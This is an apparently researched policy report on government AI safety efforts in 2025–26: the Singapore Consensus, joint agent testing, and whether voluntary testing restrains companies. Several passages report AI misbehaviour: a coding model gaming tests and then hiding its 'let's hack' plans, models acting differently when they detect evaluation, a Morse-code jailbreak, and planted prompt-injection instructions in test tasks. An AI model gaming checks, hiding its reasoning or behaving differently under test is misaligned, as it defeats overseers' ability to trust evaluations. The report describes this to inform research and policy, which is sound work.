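The conservative American Enterprise Institute's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is more critical, listing interpretability among the "high-stakes gaps" where the government might have to do more. The federal plan does have a section on interpretability, but a year has passed without an active AI Forge project, so the criticism looks fair.

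The national security think tank CNAS (2025) warned in November that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a few companies and that the government was "playing catch-up". It also doubted that voluntary information sharing would be enough. The recruitment item was supposed to help with the concentration of expertise, but CAISI was still small in late 2026 and had no permanent director.

Some people in the alignment field remained hopeful. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that relayed DARPA's call to universities, called the programme "a crucial step" towards getting alignment research into government and military use. AI Forge is better suited to that narrower goal than to making the most powerful commercial models safe.

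The AI Action Plan named CAISI to lead tests of frontier models, but the June 2026 executive order gave the main decisions to the NSA's director. A month later, Whitford and Dress (2026) wrote in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the plan's emphasis on national security now looked prescient, but that the White House's response to security flaws had "veered" from it.

Funding may be the next difficulty for the research. In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion to boost the use of AI in science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*), but Kratsios also said that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. AI Forge relies on university laboratories that depend on that funding for much of their other work.

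## What did the Singapore Consensus agree, and have governments acted on it?

More than 100 researchers and officials met in Singapore in April 2025 and agreed on which technical problems in AI safety most need work. Their list, the Singapore Consensus, binds no government. Britain and the United States fund research on much of the list, but there is little sign that they do so because of the Consensus. The international network of government institutes has kept working on how to test models, although it dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. The American government still belongs to the network but has stayed out of several joint projects.

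### Who wrote it

Singapore hosted the conference on 26 April 2025, about ten weeks after Vice President Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris. Singapore's AI safety institute published the result on 8 May and called it a "living document" (Singapore AISI, 2025). The full text is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025).

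A committee of eight professors wrote the first draft. The committee included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Max Tegmark of MIT, and two members from Tsinghua University in Beijing. They sent the draft to everyone at the conference and revised it several times after receiving comments. Two of the five people who coordinated the writing worked for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates media and promotes the technology industry.

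Participants came from 11 countries. The contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and from Tsinghua and several other Chinese research institutions. Staff of the British, Japanese, Korean, French and Singaporean institutes also took part, as did an official from the EU's AI Office. The list of contributors includes no US federal agency, and the only American official on it worked for New York City. Everyone contributed as an individual, so their participation does not commit their employers or countries.

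The Singapore Consensus also excludes AI policy research. It describes technical solutions as "necessary" but "not sufficient" for safety, and does not discuss which laws might also be needed.

### Assessing risk

The Consensus sorts research into three areas. The first is working out how likely and how severe a harm is.

The Singapore Consensus concludes that current tests cannot rule out any particular harmful ability. It cites a model that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which nobody noticed until after the model's release. It calls for efficient ways to infer abilities that a model rarely shows.

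Another is how to let outsiders test a model, ideally without the tester being able to copy it or the company being able to see the test questions. Engineers know such "double-blind" systems are possible, but someone still has to build efficient ones and decide how much access each kind of test needs. Solving this would help both AISI, which often cannot retrain the models it tests, and the NSA, which keeps its benchmarks classified.

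The contributors agreed that the models of early 2025 were too weak to cause loss of control. They disagreed about the next several years, for which expert opinion ranged from "implausible" to "likely". They treated this disagreement as a reason for research, and suggested estimating how often each promising method of control would work.

### Building trustworthy systems

The second area covers deciding what a system should do, building it, and checking that it does so.

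Developers often reward something slightly different from what they want. In one case, a model that was supposed to write working programs wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning and then passed the tests without solving the problems. When its developer trained it not to make such plans, it learned to hide them, which made the problem harder to detect.

A company can train an open model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads the model can train it further. A few dozen steps of retraining on harmful material are often enough to undo the safeguards. The contributors wanted methods that survive such tampering, including changes to what a model learns in the first place.

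The Singapore Consensus also suggests building systems that lack one of the three traits that together make AI hard to control: autonomy, breadth and skill. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely skilled but has neither breadth nor autonomy. A robotic lawnmower is autonomous but has neither breadth nor much skill. LawZero's Scientist AI, which Britain's Alignment Project helps to fund, is an attempt to combine breadth and skill without autonomy.

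To test whether a safety method works, AI researchers can deliberately train a model to misbehave when it meets a secret trigger, then check whether a method meant to detect such behaviour finds it. Medical researchers do something similar when they try treatments on mice with a disease they have induced.

### Monitoring and intervening

The third area concerns systems already in use. Researchers need reliable ways to notice when a system misbehaves and to stop or override it, even when it is more capable than the people or programs supervising it. The contributors also wanted better ways to track what AI does across society, such as marking AI-generated content and pooling records of serious accidents. Most of the methods are imperfect, so the contributors recommended using several together.

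### What can rivals safely share?

The Singapore Consensus argues that even competitors have a common interest in some of this research. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share information about accidents, because a crash frightens passengers away from both. An AI disaster could likewise harm every company and country, including those that had nothing to do with it.

The argument works only if sharing doesn't give a rival something that outweighs the gain in safety. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four dangers: that joint work would make AI more powerful everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a collaborator a chance to do harm. It then compares four kinds of work.

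| Kind of work | What rivals could share | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification (checking claims about AI) | Ways to confirm how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors learn about chips and security; a rival plants a hidden flaw that lets it cheat |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident; standards for safety plans | Countries write standards that favour their own companies |
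| Infrastructure | Software for running tests; shared computers | The same tools speed up work on more powerful AI |
| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased answers; tests in many languages | Weapons and hacking knowledge leaks; testers reveal how to get more out of a model |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols to be the easier areas. Sharing a safety device has a good precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that stop anyone setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The locks were simple enough to explain without giving away how the weapons worked, and Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them too.

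Evaluations are harder because a good tester tries to find the most a model can do. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers. That instruction is just as useful to a competitor who wants a better product as it is to a tester.

This complicates the Consensus, which includes "risk evaluations" among its areas of mutual interest. The contributors partly distinguished between sharing results and sharing methods. They thought a country might want to warn others that a new model could help criminals, but that methods for bringing out more dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share.

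Some of the priorities do not fit the aviation comparison. For example, the contributors wanted ways to stop outsiders from copying a closed model's abilities by training another model on its answers. This would benefit a company with a leading model, but not one trying to catch up by copying it.

Even allies find it hard to share testing. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI, which had tested American models jointly with the US government's own institute. Cooperation with China on testing the same models is much less likely.

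### What the institutes tested together

The international network of institutes had started joint testing before the Singapore conference. The Canadian government's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. (That is slightly fewer than the "more than ten countries" in Longterm Wiki.)

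The network ran its first joint test in November 2024 and its second in February 2025. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The United States does not appear among the participants, so it was absent from the network's tests before the Commerce Department renamed the American institute.

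The third test, in July 2025, was the largest, and again the United States did not take part. The Australian government reported that the United States did send someone to the network's meeting in Vancouver that month, where members presented the results. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in full. The exercise tested AI agents and had two parts.

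Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information. The testers collected about 160 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages, including Hindi, Kiswahili and Korean. The agents used simulated tools, such as email, so nobody could come to harm. Some tasks were openly malicious. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file contained a planted instruction to send private data to a stranger. The subtlest were harmless requests that needed some care, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

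The agents did badly. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports a pass rate of about 40% in English. The better of the two agents passed about 57% of the tasks in its best language, and the other about 35%. In an earlier joint test that used ordinary conversation, the best results were about 99%.

These numbers make the agents look somewhat more dangerous than they were. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request, and on the tasks that needed care it could fail because it couldn't use its tools. Still, the drop is large, and an agent that reads email and moves money can do more damage than a chatbot.

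The testers also checked whether two other AI models could do the marking. One disagreed with human markers on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%, and in most languages they were too lenient. These results are a warning to the many evaluators who would like to automate marking because human marking is slow.

AISI led the part on hacking, which used two open models. The institutes changed one setting at a time to see how much it affected the results. Making the answers more random lowered one model's score but hardly affected the other's. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. The testers cautioned that stronger models might behave differently, and AISI's 2026 results confirmed this. The testers also found that the models had run into faults in the test computers on 13–40%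 of the tasks they failed, which may have made the models look weaker than they were.

The tests were not safety checks on new products. The institutes did not name the models, and said they cared more about testing methods than results. But the tests addressed the measurement problems that the Consensus describes, and the network chose subjects that members could discuss without revealing much. Testing in many languages is also something no institute can do well alone.

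### The network drops "safety"

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego the week before, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, dated 9 December, gives the new name. The trade publication MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

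The language changed along with the name. In 2024 the members described themselves as technical organisations that "aim to advance AI safety". The British announcement uses "safety" only in the old name, and ministers wrote instead about measurement, public trust and the adoption of AI.

The membership, including the United States, did not change. The new name describes the joint tests more accurately than the old one did, since they were all measurement exercises. Singapore's and Canada's institutes still have "safety" in their names.

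The network met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guidance on good practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for independent evaluators and covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, and bring out a model's full abilities. Members wrote it to complement a set of NIST guidelines, so American work still influenced the network even though American testers had missed the second and third joint exercises.

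Canada's institute published a separate paper recommending that evaluators be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but withhold weapons data, hacking tasks and details of successful jailbreaks. Bucknall and colleagues drew a similar line. This approach would have let CAISI keep publishing scores after June 2026.

### Two more reports in 2026

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, has broader official backing than the Consensus. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February. Twenty-nine countries, including China, nominated experts to advise them, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States took part in an interim edition in 2024 but declined to back the second.

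The 2026 International AI Safety Report covers only risks from the most advanced AI and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. British ministers had narrowed AISI's remit in a similar way a year earlier, though Bengio said the report's narrower scope was meant to complement the work of a new UN scientific panel. The report still has a separate section on loss of control. AISI, which no longer has "safety" in its name, provides the secretariat together with Mila, a Canadian research institute.

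The report finds that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often detect that they are being tested and behave differently when they do. This affects every government that tests models. The report makes no policy recommendations.

Singapore held a second conference on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. Staff from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei contributed alongside people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Again, no US federal agency is on the list. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, made three main changes:

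- They added a fourth area, societal resilience, because attempts to prevent harm had not been enough. It includes patching software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

- They put more weight on models that undermine tests. Claude Opus 4.6 remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo Research could not tell from its results whether the model was aligned.

- They wrote a companion report on AI agents, with ten principles such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it. Companies could apply some of these now, without waiting for more research.

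The second edition also warns more strongly about loss of control. The contributors still thought current systems were too weak to cause it, but they reported "credible fears" that some agents might soon spread through computer networks like an invasive species.

### Which priorities have public money?

The large British and American programmes cover a good part of the list.

| Priority | Main public programmes | State in late 2026 |
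| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | AISI, CAISSI, the NSA | Continuing; American results mostly secret |
| Better measurement | The international network, NIST | Continuing; first joint guidance finished |
| Alignment | Britain's Alignment Project | 60 projects; second round postponed |
| Provable safety | ARIA's Safeguarded AI | Continuing, with more focus on cybersecurity |
| Interpretability and robustness | America's AI Forge | No active projects in late August |
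| Keeping control of powerful systems | AISI, AI Forge | AISI's studies continuing |

The match is weak evidence that governments acted on the Consensus. The Singapore Consensus drew partly on research agendas that AISI and NIST had already written, so some of its priorities came from the governments that now fund them. Britain announced the Alignment Project less than three months after the Consensus came out, which is very little time to design a fund from scratch.

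Some priorities have no comparable public programme. None of the three main research funds (the Alignment Project, Safeguarded AI and AI Forge) is mainly about making open models resistant to tampering, sharing reports of accidents, or verifying that a rival is keeping an agreement about AI, though smaller grants for all of these may well exist. The gap in verification is strange if governments want to keep the option of a serious treaty on AI, because any such treaty would need it. Bucknall and colleagues also thought verification was the area where rivals could most easily work together.

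Singapore has mostly contributed organisers and testers. It hosted both conferences and led half of the largest joint test. Its institute and South Korea's have since tested whether agents can do routine office work without leaking data. Singapore's institute also held a contest in which people from 14 countries looked for leaks in AI applications. Singapore AISI (2026) describes both projects.

### Agreement among researchers is not policy

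The Consensus was arguably easy to reach. Researchers tend to agree that research needs more money, and companies can endorse a list that gives them no specific obligations. The 2026 contributors admitted that they did not all agree on how to rank the priorities, but a government with a limited budget needs such a ranking.

Scientists also cooperated across borders before the Consensus. Since 2017, Americans who write about AI safety have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, according to Bucknall and colleagues. The two governments cooperated far less.

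Since then, several governments have talked less about safety. The G7 has scaled back its safety concerns and talks more about prosperity, according to Lawfare. Axios (2025) reported that officials from Singapore, Finland and India spoke at a September 2025 event on "red lines" for AI during the UN General Assembly, but no American officials did. When the UN's scientific panel presented its first report in 2026, the United States sent a White House adviser who emphasised adoption and economic growth, according to Brookings.

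But leaders' speeches are an imperfect guide to what their institutes do. The testing network, which includes five of the G7 countries, kept working while the speeches changed.

The sceptic's better evidence comes from the researchers themselves. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that framing AI as a race between great powers serves no country's people. The White House had opened its AI Action Plan with that framing a year earlier. The researchers also wrote that experts had foreseen some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives had not been enough to make companies act. More research grants will not solve that problem. The contributors asked for stronger incentives, accountability and better reporting from AI companies, all of which depend on governments.

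## Does continued testing restrain AI companies?

As far as the public can tell, testing by itself has restrained AI companies very little. Companies have fixed flaws that the British and American government institutes found, but no public record shows that either institute delayed a release. The institutes' defenders reply that testing gives governments the staff and knowledge they would need to enforce binding rules. By early December 2026, the US Congress had three serious proposals for such rules, but none had become law, and the British business secretary had rejected a legal duty to test models before release.

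### The case against counting tests as restraint

The pessimists' argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A government restrains a company only if it can make the company do something it would rather not do, such as delay or cancel a release.
2. AISI and the American centre cannot do this. They see unreleased models because companies let them, and a company that dislikes their findings can go ahead anyway.
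3. So the survival of the two institutes is no evidence that governments restrain AI companies.

Zvi Mowshowitz made an early version of this argument in February 2025, when he wrote that voluntary commitments work only if somebody can and would step in. In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri applied it to AISI's lack of legal powers. The fullest official version came that month in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of British MPs from three parties. The committee called AISI's work "invaluable" but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or "action when public and company safety assessments differ". The last of these matters most for restraint, because the developer decides whether to release a model that AISI thinks is too dangerous.

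The first premise is a little too strict, because a tester without powers can still change what a company does by telling it something it did not know or by alerting ministers and customers. But a company that is glad to learn of a flaw is being helped rather than restrained, and ministers and customers can only apply pressure if the findings reach them. Since June 2026 the American centre's findings have mostly stayed inside the government.

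The second premise is true of the institutes but not of the whole American government. The Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities and opposed the company's plan to offer Mythos more widely. Marcus wrote in September that Trump, who says he is against regulating AI, "is in fact regulating AI" through the secret framework. A government can evidently restrain companies without a licensing law. But outsiders cannot predict or check this kind of pressure, and it does not have to depend on what the testers find.

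*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay on a forum for people worried about AI, makes a more radical objection. It argues that evaluators assume companies may carry on until someone shows that a particular system is dangerous, which it calls "a complete reversal of the burden of proof". It cites AISI's admission that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety. If tests can reveal danger but never establish safety, a government that acts only on proven danger will let through every danger its testers miss, even if AISI gains the power to block releases.

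This objection is logically sound, but nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is safe, so a government that accepted it and demanded proof would in effect be banning new models. Some people want such a ban, but most governments do not. People who disagree about the value of testing are therefore often disagreeing about whether AI development should continue.

### Fixes, delays and silence

The clearest fixes are OpenAI's repair of ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's changes to its filters. Both companies credited the testers, so there is little doubt that testing led to the fixes. But neither company had much reason to resist. A hijacked agent is bad for OpenAI's customers and therefore for OpenAI, and the repair did not delay a launch.

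Delays are much harder to find. Anthropic itself chose to restrict Mythos Preview to selected partners. The administration's later order to suspend a model did restrain the company, but CAISI has published no finding that explains the order.

In other cases, testing had no visible effect. AISI reported no response from Z.ai to its findings on GLM-5.2. Its Trends Report did not name the companies whose safeguards AISI had beaten, so outsiders cannot check which of them made improvements.

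These cases suggest that government tests lead a company to change its product when the repair is cheap and the company wants it anyway. There are too few cases to show what would happen if a test result threatened an important launch.

### How often do companies respond in public?

The best systematic evidence is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Harvard Belfer Center study that Stephen Casper and three colleagues published on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 reports on frontier models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. They extracted 1,120 findings from these reports and kept the adverse ones that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible hazard under the companies' own safety policies.

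They then looked for a company response to each finding that met their criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if it was a specific, proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. The company also had to document it publicly and say that it was responding to the finding.

| What the researchers counted | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
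| Adverse findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| – with a qualifying company response | 25 (14%) |
| – without one | 154 (86%) |
| Adverse findings that policymakers took up | 40 of 211 |
| Cases of binding action by policymakers | 1 |

The last row comes closest to directly measuring the pessimists' claim. Policymakers took up about one in five adverse findings, but only one of those cases involved a requirement that a company had to obey.

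The 86% figure is easier to misread. It counts a company as not having responded if the company repaired a flaw quietly or announced a repair without crediting the people who found the flaw. The sample can also miss successes that the public knows about mainly from the company, such as the repair of ChatGPT Agent. Companies can also keep private the findings they ignored, which biases the figure in the other direction. The figure combines government testers' findings with those of academics, whom a company can more easily overlook.

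The study therefore shows that the public can confirm a proper response to only 14% of serious warnings, not that companies ignore the other 86%. This is still a bad result for a voluntary system, because customers and legislators can't put pressure on a company if they don't know whether it acted.

### Why access is not enough

To show that a test changed a company's behaviour, an outsider would need to know what the testers found, when they told the company, what it had been planning to do and what it did next. Companies sometimes publish the findings and their response, but seldom their earlier plans. Without those plans, an outsider can't tell whether a company postponed a launch because of a warning from AISI or because its engineers were running late, or whether a new safeguard was a response to testing or had already been in preparation for months.

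Contracts can hide even more from the public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses reviews by outsiders who work inside a company, and warns about "exit clauses" that let the developer keep adverse findings secret, so readers learn only that a review took place. Such clauses may persuade reluctant companies to take part, but they are avoidable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR confidential information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval.

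In September 2026 several companies promised outsiders much deeper access. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a fair warning about those promises. If the company controls the questions or the final text, an evaluator may see everything and still give the public no evidence to judge. To prevent this, more than 100 researchers and other signatories of an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asked for evaluators to have full editorial control, for openness about methods and terms, and for a ban on payments that depend on the findings.

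OpenAI's next steps show how weak a voluntary promise can be. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer to embed evaluators with the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but wrote that the agreements did not meet Altman's commitment. If he is right, OpenAI delivered less than Altman had promised about two months earlier, and no one had the authority to enforce the original pledge.

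Evaluators who depend on invitations also have a reason to soften their criticism. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the Forum's independence rules cannot remove that incentive, because an evaluator who criticises a company may not be asked back. AISI and the American centre have the same incentive, but their staff are unusual in not relying on the companies for their salaries. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations that companies cited in 75 system cards. The companies did 68% of them themselves and funded some of the outside evaluators who examined their models.

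Even a tester with the power to block a launch would miss problems that arise before the final version exists. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test. The danger also depends partly on how well the company monitors its models. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is offering to do the embedded work it recommends, but AISI made the same point about early risks in October.

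### Does testing prepare the way for binding rules?

The main reply to the pessimists is that a government cannot enforce a safety standard if nobody on its staff can measure whether a model meets it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) published before its renaming, describes the institute's mission as giving governments "an empirical understanding" of how safe these systems are. AISI had already built one of the world's largest teams to do this. A government that waited for a law before hiring such people would lose years.

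*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), makes a similar argument about SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in rules that do not work, while those that wait may leave society exposed. California chose to collect evidence first. Companies design their own methods of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies get powers to verify what the companies say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

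SB 53 goes further than AISI's agreements because companies cannot opt out of a law, but it does not require them to ask permission before a release. Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 should not be "the final chapter" of American AI policy. They want California to strengthen its evaluation system, make sure the government hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

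Verification is the difficult half of their formula. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts or food supply chains. California is therefore asking officials to check claims with methods that researchers are still developing. This supports the reply to the pessimists, because somebody has to develop those methods and government testers are among the few who can try them on unreleased models.

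Some evidence from legislators also supports the reply that testing prepares the way for rules. The British MPs who complained about AISI's lack of power wanted to protect and strengthen it, and one of the new American proposals would give powers to the existing US centre. But the reply holds only if a government eventually makes rules.

### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, such as those California might pass.

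| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who would test | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main rule | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model | Models must meet government standards before internal or public use |

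Any of the three proposals would give the government the power the pessimists say it lacks. The MONITOR Act comes closest to moving the burden of proof onto companies, because they could not release an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues describe as testing models before internal use. Such testing would address Apollo's complaint. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would let the American centre limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues believe the centre could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

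The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to start. The British AI minister told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models were well ahead of the trend (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). At that rate, the tasks would be about 12 times as long by the time those measures started.

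The SAFE AI Act is also the only proposal with a Republican backer, and it has just one. Any of the three would need Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto. In the meantime, the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. That may do some good, but it is another instruction the administration could withdraw at any time.

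### Britain's fear of losing access

Britain has no comparable bill, although Peter Kyle said in February 2025 that he would make the voluntary agreements mandatory. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that members of the House of Lords asked in September 2026 for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. A month later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go.

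Ministers have instead sought some powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to which they tabled an amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as helping the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. More detailed rules would follow consultation with industry.

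A critic, Smith (2026), reads the amendment much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. She thinks the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, order them to test their models and punish them for refusing, provided that an energy company, for example, relied on their technology. MPs considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, and it was still going through Parliament four days later, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). If Smith is right, Britain is closer to binding powers over AI companies than the lack of a frontier AI bill suggests, though only for risks to computer systems and the services that depend on them.

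*Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. He feared that if Britain passed such a law, it might find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". Officials also worried that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator.

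In Britain, the wish to protect voluntary testing has become a reason not to introduce binding rules. This is a serious problem for the institutes' defenders, who present voluntary testing as a first step towards such rules.

Reynolds's worry has some basis. American and Chinese companies make most of the best models, and Britain has little power over them. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The EU already has an AI Act, so the four-point gap suggests roughly how many more releases might be delayed or withheld in Britain if it passed a law, though other European rules may explain some of the gap. Companies could cut off AISI's early access more easily than they could give up British customers. But under the voluntary system, a request from the White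 House was enough to interrupt that access in September.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the MPs' committee, answers that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His committee found ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of any legal right to examine models or power to halt their use. It also wants to explore a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when Britain holds the G20 presidency. If the United States and China joined, a convention would meet Reynolds's objection that no country can do this alone.

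### Why would a company want a better-funded tester?

OpenAI and other companies have asked for more money for the American centre, which can test their models but cannot stop them. On a charitable reading, they want competent examiners. A centre with more staff could finish its tests faster, make fewer mistakes and use secret knowledge about weapons that companies lack. It could also examine competitors, so a careful company would not be at a disadvantage. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that outside tests provide "additional evidence" for the company's claims about what its models can do and how well its safeguards work.

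On a suspicious reading, a friendly tester without powers is good publicity and makes a real regulator look unnecessary. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, gives this some support, although he writes about a different company. He examined a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers and judged it much weaker than the version of the FRONTIER Act then under discussion. He thought the draft might even make preventing the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

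A request for funding fits both readings, since a bigger budget for the centre would not oblige any company to do anything. A better test of which reading is right is whether the same companies support a legal power to block their own models. OpenAI's leaders have called for standards to keep people in control of AI, which goes further than asking for funding. The three proposals in Congress offer a harder test because they would let the government block models.
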